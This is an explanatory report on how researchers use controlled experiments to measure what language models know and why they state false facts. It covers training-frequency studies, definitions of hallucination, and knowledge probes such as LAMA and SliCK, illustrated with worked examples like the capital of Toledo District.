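# How controlled experiments measure what language models know and why they state false facts

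## What does it mean to say that a language model knows a fact or hallucinates one?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by running the model over a very large body of text. The model absorbs many facts during training, so it can answer that the capital of France is Paris without using a database. But when a user asks about a minor composer or a district of Belize, it may give a false answer in the same tone. Researchers call such answers hallucinations. They study them with controlled experiments, in which they change one thing about the training, the question or the prompt, hold the rest fixed, and measure how the answers change. Researchers don't all define "know" and "hallucinate" the same way, and results that seem to conflict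 sometimes rest on different definitions.

Many commercial assistants now search the web before they answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) separates parametric models, which rely on their weights, from tool-augmented ones, which fetch outside information while they answer. Experiments on knowledge usually turn the tools off, because an answer copied from a web page reveals little about the weights. This is called closed-book question answering, and the facts a model can produce this way are called its parametric knowledge.

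### How facts enter the weights

In pre-training, the first stage of training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The procedure treats a factual sentence such as "The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda" like any other text to predict. A model that reliably predicts the last two words has, in a loose sense, stored the fact.

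*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a model storing a fact in small gains, with the probability it assigns to the fact rising at each encounter and then partly falling back until the next. On this account, a model retains a fact that appears in thousands of documents but may lose one that appears only twice. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) points out that a stored sentence doesn't guarantee a usable fact, since a model can reproduce a training sentence word for word and still fail to answer a question about its content.

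For that reason *Physics of Language Models* treats memorising text and memorising knowledge as different things.

A pre-trained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) supports the common view that a model gets most of its facts in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. Fine-tuning examples can also contain facts that are new to the model, and whether this does harm is a separate question.

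### From probabilities to an answer

To answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole answer *a*, with tokens a₁ to aₙ, to a question *q* is therefore a product:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

A decoding method uses the probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by making each token's chance proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most probable tokens, and researchers write greedy decoding as T = 0.

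Suppose we ask a model, "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Its first token is "Bel" with probability 0.5, "Punta" with 0.4 and "San" with 0.1 (all numbers here are invented). If it starts with "Bel", it continues with "mopan" (0.6) or "ize City" (0.4). If it starts with "Punta", it continues with "Gorda" (0.95) or "Negra" (0.05).

| Answer | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
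| Punta Gorda (correct) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Belmopan | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Belize City | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Greedy decoding picks "Bel" and then "mopan", which gives a wrong answer, even though the correct one, Punta Gorda, is the most probable complete answer at T = 1. A researcher who records only the greedy answer will mark the fact as unknown, although twenty answers sampled at T = 1 would include Punta Gorda seven or eight times on average. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason to doubt that a single generated answer can reveal what a model knows.

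### One fact, from database to grade

Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District, in southern Belize. This fact can illustrate how researchers create a test question. Many studies start from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. According to the University of Edinburgh's *getting started* guide, each thing in Wikidata has an identifying number (the writer Douglas Adams is Q42) and a list of statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. Researchers call such a statement a triplet and its predicate a relation. The triplet for this fact is (Toledo District, capital, Punta Gorda).

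Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, turned triplets like this one into a dataset called EntityQuestions. They chose 24 relations and wrote a question template for each. The relation "capital" (P36 in Wikidata) became "What is the capital of [E]?", and "place of birth" (P19) became "Where was [E] born?" The triplet's subject replaces [E], and its object becomes the gold answer, the one the dataset treats as correct. They used triplets supported by a matching sentence in Wikipedia and left out relations with very few possible answers, such as gender. They were studying search systems that find passages. Later researchers used the same questions closed-book, meaning without the passages.

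Questions generated from templates can be ambiguous. One EntityQuestions item reads "Where is Benedict located?", with Hubbard County as its gold answer. The United States has several places called Benedict, and the question does not specify the one in Minnesota.

A crude way to grade an answer is to check whether it exactly matches the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Punta Gorda", this method rejects "Belmopan", but it also rejects "the town of Punta Gorda", which is right. Researchers now often prompt a second language model to compare the two answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a grader that assigns one of four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct, or other. "Partially correct" covers answers at the wrong level of detail. For example, the composer Arve Furset comes from Askvoll in western Norway, so "Norway" is true but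 not specific enough. "Other" covers refusals and answers that the grader cannot verify.

Even when a model answers correctly, people can disagree about whether it knows the fact. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes an influential early test in which a model counted as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model can fill one gap correctly and fail on a paraphrase. It is also debatable whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Philosophers and computer scientists surveyed for the paper preferred different definitions. From here on, this report uses "know" to describe what a model can do with its weights alone, without claiming that the model believes or understands anything. How much a model must be able to do to count as knowing a fact, and over how many phrasings,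 depends on the formal measure a study uses.

### The senses of "hallucination"

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, true or not. As models began to answer questions without a document, the term came to include factual errors. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from a source, from factuality hallucinations, which are false about the world.

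The same answer can be a hallucination under one definition and correct under the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher could call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering could call it correct.

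Yona and colleagues prefer to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident error, which they define as "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". A wrong answer that the model offers as a guess therefore does not count. A model that sounds confident may still give a different answer each time it is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to respond only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

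Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, want to distinguish hallucination from factual error. They count an output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. The first two rows below adapt examples from Bang and colleagues, and the third comes from Liu and colleagues.

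| Output | False about the world? | Contradicts a supplied document? | Confident falsehood? | Inconsistent with training data or input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars; the model, told to follow it, answers Paris | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| In late 2024, a model with training data up to 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics | Yes | No document | Yes | No |
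| "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" (Jon Fosse won) | Yes | No document | Yes | Yes, unless a training text makes the same claim |
| "Possibly Belmopan, but I am not sure" | Yes, if the grader ignores the hedge | No document | No | Yes, unless a training text makes the same claim |

Bang and colleagues reasonably argue that it can be hard to settle what is true about the world, whereas the training data are a fixed reference. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of a large commercial model, so for short questions with a recorded answer, it is easier to check statements against the world. Kalai and colleagues observe that if all the training text were true, it could not support a false statement, so the two definitions classify false statements differently only where the training text is mistaken or out of date.

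Here, hallucination means a statement that is false about the world but presented as if it were true. In practice, the condition about confidence rarely affects which answers count, because many experiments ask for only a name or date and so leave no room to express doubt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual evaluations because their correctness scores don't distinguish confident errors from openly uncertain ones.

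### One wrong answer, several causes

Suppose a model answers the question about Toledo District with "Belmopan", which is the capital of Belize as a whole. The grader marks the answer incorrect, which lowers the model's accuracy, but at least four different histories could have led to that answer.

The model may not contain the fact, perhaps because the training text never mentioned the district's capital or mentioned it too rarely for the model to retain it. The model may then give the city that most often appears near "capital" and "Belize".

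A model may have stored a fact but be unable to recall it for a particular question. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but can't name the band when asked who played its first gig there. Similarly, a model might correctly complete a Wikipedia sentence about Toledo District but fail to answer a direct question about the same fact.

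The model may have learned something false. Web pages contain mistakes, and a model trained on "Belmopan, capital of Toledo" often enough would repeat it. More training of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

Or the prompt may have steered the model away from the right answer. Researchers often put a few questions with answers before the real one to show the model the format. If those questions ask for the capitals of France, Japan and Peru, the pattern makes a national capital such as Belmopan a more likely answer.

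*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divides this list into errors where the model lacks the correct answer and errors it makes despite having it. A model that lacks the answer needs more or better training text, or a search tool, while a model that has the answer but fails to give it may need only a different prompt or a different way of being trained to answer.

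The Toledo question is a published example. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked it of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, placing different sets of solved questions before it and using greedy decoding each time. The model answered Belmopan after some sets and Punta Gorda after others. This is evidence against the model simply lacking the fact, although a lucky guess among the towns of Belize remains possible. One graded answer is also weak evidence of what a model knows, since a different set of solved questions could have changed the grade.

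### The parts of an experiment

To tell such causes apart, a researcher has to design a test in which they would produce different results. A *hypothesis* is a claim that those results could contradict. For the last cause, displacement by the prompt, the hypothesis is that solved questions about national capitals make a model more likely to name the national capital when asked for the capital of a district. "Prompts affect answers" would be too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

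The *manipulated variable* is what the researcher deliberately changes, here whether the solved questions concern countries or districts. The *outcome measure* is what the researcher then records, for instance the percentage of 500 district questions on which the greedy answer is the national capital. It is best to choose this measure before the experiment, because a researcher who looks at several afterwards can usually find one that supports the hypothesis.

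A *confounder* is a factor that varies together with the manipulated variable and could produce the result instead. Suppose the solved questions about districts all come from Central America and those about countries come from Europe. If the model does better after the first set, the cause could be the mention of a nearby region rather than the type of capital. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues decided against using invented facts as new knowledge for a similar reason. A model may treat invented facts differently from real ones, so novelty and fakeness would have varied together. Guessable answers can also be a confounder. For example, a model can answer "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" by copying "Volvo" from the question.

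A *control condition* matches the tested condition in everything except the factor under study. For the Toledo experiment, one prompt could ask for the capital of Guatemala and the other for the capital of Petén, a department of Guatemala. Both prompts would use the same countries and the same number of solved questions, and both would be tested on the same 500 questions with greedy decoding. If the model gives national capitals more often after the first prompt, the hypothesis gains support. If it gives them equally often after both, this feature of the prompt probably did not cause the errors, and absence, poor access and false learning all remain possible explanations.

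## How does a puzzle about factual errors become a hypothesis that can be tested?

The Toledo experiment began with a specific hypothesis. Researchers usually begin with less, namely a pattern in the errors that several causes could produce. One such pattern is that language models answer questions about famous people and places better than questions about obscure ones. A common explanation is that obscure facts are rare in the training text. Researchers have tested this training-frequency hypothesis in several different ways, so it makes a good worked example of the steps from puzzle to test:

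1. *Observation.* A model names the capital of France but not the capital of Toledo District, and the same happens with many other famous and obscure places.
2. *Conjecture.* The model errs on the obscure facts because it met them too seldom in training.
3. *Operational definitions.* Each term in the conjecture needs a measuring procedure. "Seldom" could mean a low number of training documents that mention both Toledo District and Punta Gorda. "Errs" could mean that the greedy answer does not match the gold answer.
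4. *Prediction.* Accuracy should rise with the number of documents. If a model does equally well on facts with ten documents and facts with ten thousand, the conjecture is in trouble.
5. *Rival explanations.* Questions about rare facts may simply be harder. Or the fame of the subject may matter, however often the text states the particular fact.
6. *Controls.* Each rival needs a comparison that could rule it out. If rare questions are simply harder, for instance, people should do worse on them too.

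### Counting how often a model met a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, followed these steps with two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. There was too much text to count by hand, so they got the count for each question using entity linking, in which a program recognises names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person. The program took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of training text on a machine with 128 processor cores.

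For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and called these the relevant documents. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often with the answer. They dropped questions with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant the linking had failed. That is sensible, but their results therefore do not cover facts absent from the training text.

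A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. The number of relevant documents is therefore a rough proxy for how often the fact is stated. Random errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation rather than create one.

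Later studies defined frequency differently. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both entities appear in the same sentence, which excludes many entities that appear together by chance but also misses facts spread over two sentences. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counts whole documents, but "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so one count covers both languages.

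The counts are extremely uneven under any definition. In *LMEnt* (2025), a training corpus with labelled entities, only about 13,000 of 7.3 million entities have more than 1,000 hyperlinked mentions. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm of the count or group questions into ranges, such as 1 to 10 documents and 10 to 100.

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of models with public training text, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. They gave each model four solved questions before the real one and used greedy decoding. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, or weights, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents in the training text, and more than 55% of those that had around ten thousand. Every model showed the same trend on both sets of questions.

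### Are rare facts simply harder?

The result fit the prediction but did not rule out the rival explanations. To test whether the subject's fame alone could explain it, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention only the question entity, or only the answer entity. Accuracy also rose with each count. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy. A famous subject does not seem to help much if the text rarely connects it to the answer.

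Kandpal and colleagues used a different control to test whether questions with few relevant documents were simply harder. They took items from Natural Questions that five people had answered with the source text in front of them, and graded each person's answers against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. GPT-Neo models also did better on questions with fewer relevant documents when they were given a Wikipedia passage containing the answer.

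These checks make it unlikely that the rare questions are confusingly worded. They are weaker evidence about memory, because in both cases the answer was in the text provided. A rare fact could still be harder to memorise, for instance because it involves an unusual name that the model has to produce in many small tokens.

Kandpal and colleagues then changed the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents, sampled 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had few, both models did badly and the difference was small.

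This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. The questions were the same for both models, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop.

The control was still imperfect. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general loss of ability would lower those scores too. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of C4, would have separated this general loss from the effect of the missing documents. The general loss was slight, so it probably explains little of a large drop. The experiment also compares many documents with none, so it doesn't measure the effect of reducing a thousand documents to a hundred.

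### Page views and lucky guesses

At the same time, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of frequency that is easier to collect. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata triplets with 16 relations, and recorded the monthly Wikipedia page views of each subject. Page views measure readers' interest, so they reflect a subject's frequency in the training text less directly than a document count does. But they are available for every subject, and researchers can use them with models such as GPT-3, whose developer never released the training text.

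For each of ten models, Mallen and colleagues computed the correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether the model answered correctly. A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was roughly 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model and roughly 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. Popularity therefore helped predict whether a model would be right, but left much of the variation in correctness unexplained.

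Larger models did better mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the strongest GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues extended a trend line through the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Both results are for models available in 2022. Calderon and colleagues have since found that recent models often store rare facts they can't recall, so a low score on questions about rare facts no longer shows that the model lacks them.

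Results on PopQA also revealed a confounder that averaging over all relations would have hidden. For the relation "country", models scored well but did no better on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Mallen and colleagues suspect that the models were guessing, since the name of a person or town often hints at a country, and for a relation with few possible answers, such as colour, a model can just give the most common one. Correct guesses about obscure subjects make frequency look less important than it is. Mixing relations could also make frequency look more important than it is, if obscure subjects happened to come with harder relations. Mallen and colleagues computed the correlation between popularity and accuracy separately for each relation and found it was positive for almost all of them.

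### A causal estimate without retraining

Retraining a model is expensive. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used existing models and careful comparisons to try to estimate what retraining would show. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill a gap in a sentence. These models were trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the researchers could count how often any subject and object appeared in the same sentence.

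Elazar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model picks an object merely because it often appears near the subject. In the training text, the browser Safari appears in the same sentence as Apple 269 times and as Google 256 times. Apple appears with Safari most often and is also its developer, so the answer "Apple" could come from knowledge or from mere association. The researchers therefore added sentences that need a different answer, such as "Safari was sold to ___" and "Paris is not the capital of ___". BERT still completed the second sentence with "France".

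The estimate itself takes three steps. They first drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables they assumed could influence which others. The graph identified the size of the co-occurrence count as a confounder, so they sorted subject-object pairs into five ranges of that count. They then matched cases: for the same subject and sentence, they compared the most frequent companion with the next most frequent one. Finally, they averaged over the ranges with the formula

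P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Y is the event that the model chooses the candidate object, X indicates whether the candidate is the object that appears most often with the subject, and Z is the range of the count. The notation do(X) means that we set X ourselves instead of observing it.

Suppose there are two ranges, and 60% of pairs fall in the low one (all numbers are invented). In the low range, the model chooses the top companion 30% of the time and the runner-up 20%. In the high range, the figures are 70% and 40%. The adjusted rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46% for top companions and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28% for runners-up, so the estimated effect is 18 percentage points.

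The actual estimate for the standard BERT model was 18.5 points. The average across 25 copies trained from different random starting points was 17.8, so chance in training does not explain the effect. The effect varied by relation, from almost nothing for occupations to about 58 points for capitals. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. Models with random weights, which had learned nothing, showed effects within half a point of zero. A hypothetical model that always answered correctly had an effect of 0.2 points, so correct answers alone could not have produced the result.

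This complicates the training-frequency hypothesis. A model may do better on common facts partly because the answer often appears with the subject in the training text, even if the model hasn't learned the relation between them.

The graph is the weak point because the calculation gives a causal effect only if no unmeasured factor influences both the counts and the predictions. Elazar and colleagues say they cannot test this assumption. Their gap-filling models also work differently from current ones.

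### Tests on open training data since 2025

Much of the recent work uses OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with their training text and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for some 10,000 terms. They counted how often each pair of terms appeared in the same training sequence, the block of text that a model processes at once. For each of 25 relations, they then fitted one simple formula to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The formula turns the activations for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into those from which the model produces the object, such as "trumpet".

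Researchers tested a formula by using it to edit a model's activations, for example so that it would say Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data (*r* = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) appeared overall. In OLMo-7B, edits worked almost every time once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000.

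The 0.82 is not comparable with the 0.1 to 0.4 in PopQA because Merullo and colleagues averaged over whole relations, which removes much of the noise in single answers. They also changed the activations but not the frequencies, so the link between frequency and the formula is still a correlation.

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same fact using different names for its subject. Pythia-12B, whose training text is public, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. The correct answer was the same both times, so only the name could have changed the result.

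Nishida and colleagues then asked whether accuracy depends on how often the training text mentions a person or how often it uses a particular name for them. The two frequencies rise together, so they used partial correlation, which removes the part of each variable that a third one can predict. They tested ten models with public training text on questions that used the standard Wikipedia name. After this adjustment, accuracy still correlated with how often the text mentioned the entity under any name (0.10 to 0.20), while the frequency of the Wikipedia name added almost nothing. Text that calls David Guetta "Jack Back" may therefore help a model answer questions that call him David Guetta. These correlations are small, and they cover only about 4,300 of the dataset's 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because the researchers had to drop names that their counting program never found.

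Experiments that change the training text provide evidence that exposure to documents relevant to a fact affects whether a model learns it. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes adding and removing such documents for particular facts. Adding them consistently promoted learning and removing them suppressed it, but models failed to learn some facts despite the additions and learned others despite the removals. Search methods miss some documents that state a fact, so learning a fact despite the removals does not prove that a model can learn it without exposure.

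Training on even one document can change the probability a language model assigns to it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted one document from each of 4,832 matched pairs into the training of OLMo 2 and held out the other. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the average advantage was only about 2% per token, and a small increase in a document's probability doesn't mean the model can answer a question correctly.

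The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact also depends on how it trains. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares models trained with 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on synthetic data in which each fact appeared a set number of times. The 4-bit model fell behind first on facts that appeared 256 times and later on rarer ones. By the end of training, the two models recalled facts with 32 or more exposures about equally well. A fact can therefore appear often enough for one model to learn it but not for another trained on the same text.

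Some results limit the hypothesis. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of models' false statements about where US senators went to college in *HALOGEN*. The correct college was often in the training text, or in C4 when the training text was not public. They note that a causal test is still to come. *MemoReason* (2026) reports no clear relationship between the frequency of names in a document and how much an OLMo-3 model's accuracy changed when invented names replaced them (*r* = −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03). But the model read the document before answering, so the result is only weak evidence about recall from the weights.

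Frequency raises the chance that a model will answer correctly, and the retraining experiments make it hard to explain this as just a side effect of difficulty. But researchers have not yet found a threshold count that separates the facts a model will get right from those it will get wrong.

### Five kinds of design

The studies of this one hypothesis use five kinds of design, and each leaves a different question open.

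| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Kandpal and colleagues compare document counts with accuracy | Two quantities rise together across thousands of facts, even in models too large to retrain | Whether one causes the other or a third factor drives both |
| Matched comparison | Elazar and colleagues compare the two most frequent companions of the same subject | A difference remains after adjustment for the known confounders | That no unmeasured confounder remains |
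| Change to the prompt | Nishida and colleagues ask about one fact under two names | The wording changes the answer while the weights stay the same | How the fact entered the weights, or that a fact is absent because every tested wording fails |
| Change to the training data | Kandpal and colleagues delete documents and retrain | The text affects what the model later answers | Which feature of the text mattered, or whether a much larger model would react in the same way |
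| Change to the activations | Merullo and colleagues edit the activations for a musician | An internal state can change the answer | What in the training text produced that state, or that the model normally relies on it |

Researchers often choose which design to try first based on how much time and computation it requires. They can change a prompt in minutes and compute a correlation as soon as they have the counts, but changing the pre-training text requires a new training run. Experiments that change training data therefore tend to use small models. *Hubble* (2025) provides trained models with inserted texts, so other researchers can study how the number of copies and their timing affect memorization without training their own models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many experiments in a single training run, using models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Sharing a run introduces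 a confounder, because the text inserted for one experiment could affect the result of another.

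## How can one test whether a model knows a particular fact?

The frequency studies scored models over thousands of questions, so a few misjudged facts made little difference. Some experiments, though, need to determine whether the model knows each individual fact. For example, to study what happens when a model trains on facts that are new to it, a researcher must first find out which facts those are. Nobody can look this up in the weights, so most tests rely on the model's behaviour. The researcher presents a fact to the model in some form and applies a rule to its responses to decide whether it knows the fact. Different rules can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

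### Filling one gap

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a gap-filling test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). Its largest part contains about 34,000 Wikidata facts from 41 relations, with one handwritten template per relation. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate tokens to fill the gap in a sentence such as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". By the paper's definition, the model knows the fact if it ranks the correct token first.

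BERT-large, a model from 2018 with 340 million weights, passed the test on 32.3% of these facts. A program that always names the most common object for the relation scored 22.0%. The model did better on relations that pair each subject with one object, such as capitals, where it scored 74.5% and the program scored under 2%.

The rule counts near misses as failures. BERT-large assigned almost equal probabilities to Rome and Florence as Conti's birthplace, but it failed because it ranked Rome above Florence, the correct answer. It also failed on "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" because it ranked "dogs" above "dog". The test requires every answer to be a single token, so it excludes answers such as Punta Gorda.

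Petroni and colleagues call the score a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different template might retrieve a fact that theirs missed. Gap-filling also suits BERT, which reads the words on both sides of the gap, better than it suits most current models, which predict text from left to right. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that the task can underestimate what left-to-right models recall. Researchers now mostly use questions instead, such as those in EntityQuestions.

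### Asking in several wordings

If the template affects the result, one can test each fact with several templates. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 templates for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" express the same relation. They made the task easier than LAMA by limiting the model's choices to the possible answers for each relation.

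Their consistency measure is the share of template pairs on which the model gives the same answer. A relation with *n* templates has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model completes eight templates about Homeland with "Showtime" six times and "NBC" twice. The six "Showtime" answers form 15 agreeing pairs and the two "NBC" answers form one, so 16 of the 28 pairs agree and the consistency is 57%. BERT-large averaged 61.1%.

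How many facts BERT-large knows depends heavily on how the wordings are combined:

| Rule for counting a fact as known | BERT-large |
|---|---|
| Right on at least one template | 65.7% |
| Right on the original LAMA template | 48.1% |
| Right on every template | 29.5% |

The middle figure is higher than LAMA's 32.3% partly because the model had fewer candidates to choose from. More than a third of the facts count as known under the lenient rule but not under the strict one, as the gap between the top and bottom rows shows.

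Requiring a correct answer to every wording of a question rules out lucky guesses that work for only one wording, but not guesses that stay the same across wordings. The program that always names the most common object gives the same answer to every wording, and it is right on 23% of the facts.

### Educated guesses

A model can also guess from the subject's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report in *E-BERT* that BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

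Poerner and colleagues removed LAMA questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. They first removed questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, as "Apple" is part of "Apple Watch". For questions about people, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the person's name was common in, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three guesses. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

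The remaining questions are unlikely to be just harder, because a variant of BERT that received a learned list of numbers for each person or thing in place of its name lost less than one point after the same deletions. The filter does delete some questions that a model can answer from real knowledge, since a model may know that Jean Marais spoke French and also associate "Jean" with French.

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that BERT-large could score well on LAMA even when the name in the question gave no clue to the answer. In LAMA, the five most common answers for a relation cover 48% of its questions on average. Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same relations but uses every answer equally often, so the top five cover less than 8%. BERT-large's five most common predictions still covered 52% of the questions, only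 slightly less than the 58% on LAMA, and its score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

Researchers hid the subject and asked the model to complete "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations tested, the predictions without a subject correlated above 0.6 with the predictions for real subjects, so much of what the model answered came from the template.

A search for better wordings can raise a model's LAMA score without retrieving any more knowledge, which weakens the argument that the score is a lower bound on what the model knows. For questions about where people worked, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y" scored 40%. The second template asks about the wrong relation, but it leads the model to name cities that happen to be common answers in LAMA.

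Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT-type models are not reliable stores of facts. But the drop in accuracy on WIKI-UNI probably overstates how much these models guess. Making each answer appear about equally often brings in more obscure answers, and the frequency studies suggest that a model will know less about those anyway.

### SliCK: 170 answers to one question

A single top answer also hides how firmly a model holds a fact. Gekhman and colleagues, whose fine-tuning study supplied the Toledo question, needed to sort tens of thousands of facts by whether Google's PaLM 2-S knew them. They devised a method called SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. It uses questions from EntityQuestions, without those that have more than one correct answer, and works as follows:

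1. For each relation, draw ten random sets of four solved questions. One set for occupations includes the film director Nicolas Roeg and the philosopher Maurice Blondel.
2. Put each set before the question under test, such as "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?", and record the greedy answer.
3. Sample 16 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.5, choosing each token from the 40 most probable ones.
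4. Mark an answer correct if it exactly matches the gold answer, here "geneticist".

This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers. From them, Gekhman and colleagues estimate a quantity they write as P_Correct(*q*, *a*; *M*, *T*). It is the probability that model *M* gives the correct answer *a* to question *q* when it sees a random set of solved questions and decodes at temperature *T*. For *T* = 0 the estimate is the share of the 10 greedy answers that are correct, and for *T* > 0 it is the share of the 160 sampled answers. The two shares place each fact in one of four categories:

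| Category | P_Correct at T = 0 | P_Correct at T > 0 | Question and gold answer | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | Any value | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Greedy: Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Between 0 and 1 | Any value | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Greedy: Belmopan after some sets, Punta Gorda after others |
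| WeaklyKnown | 0 | Above 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

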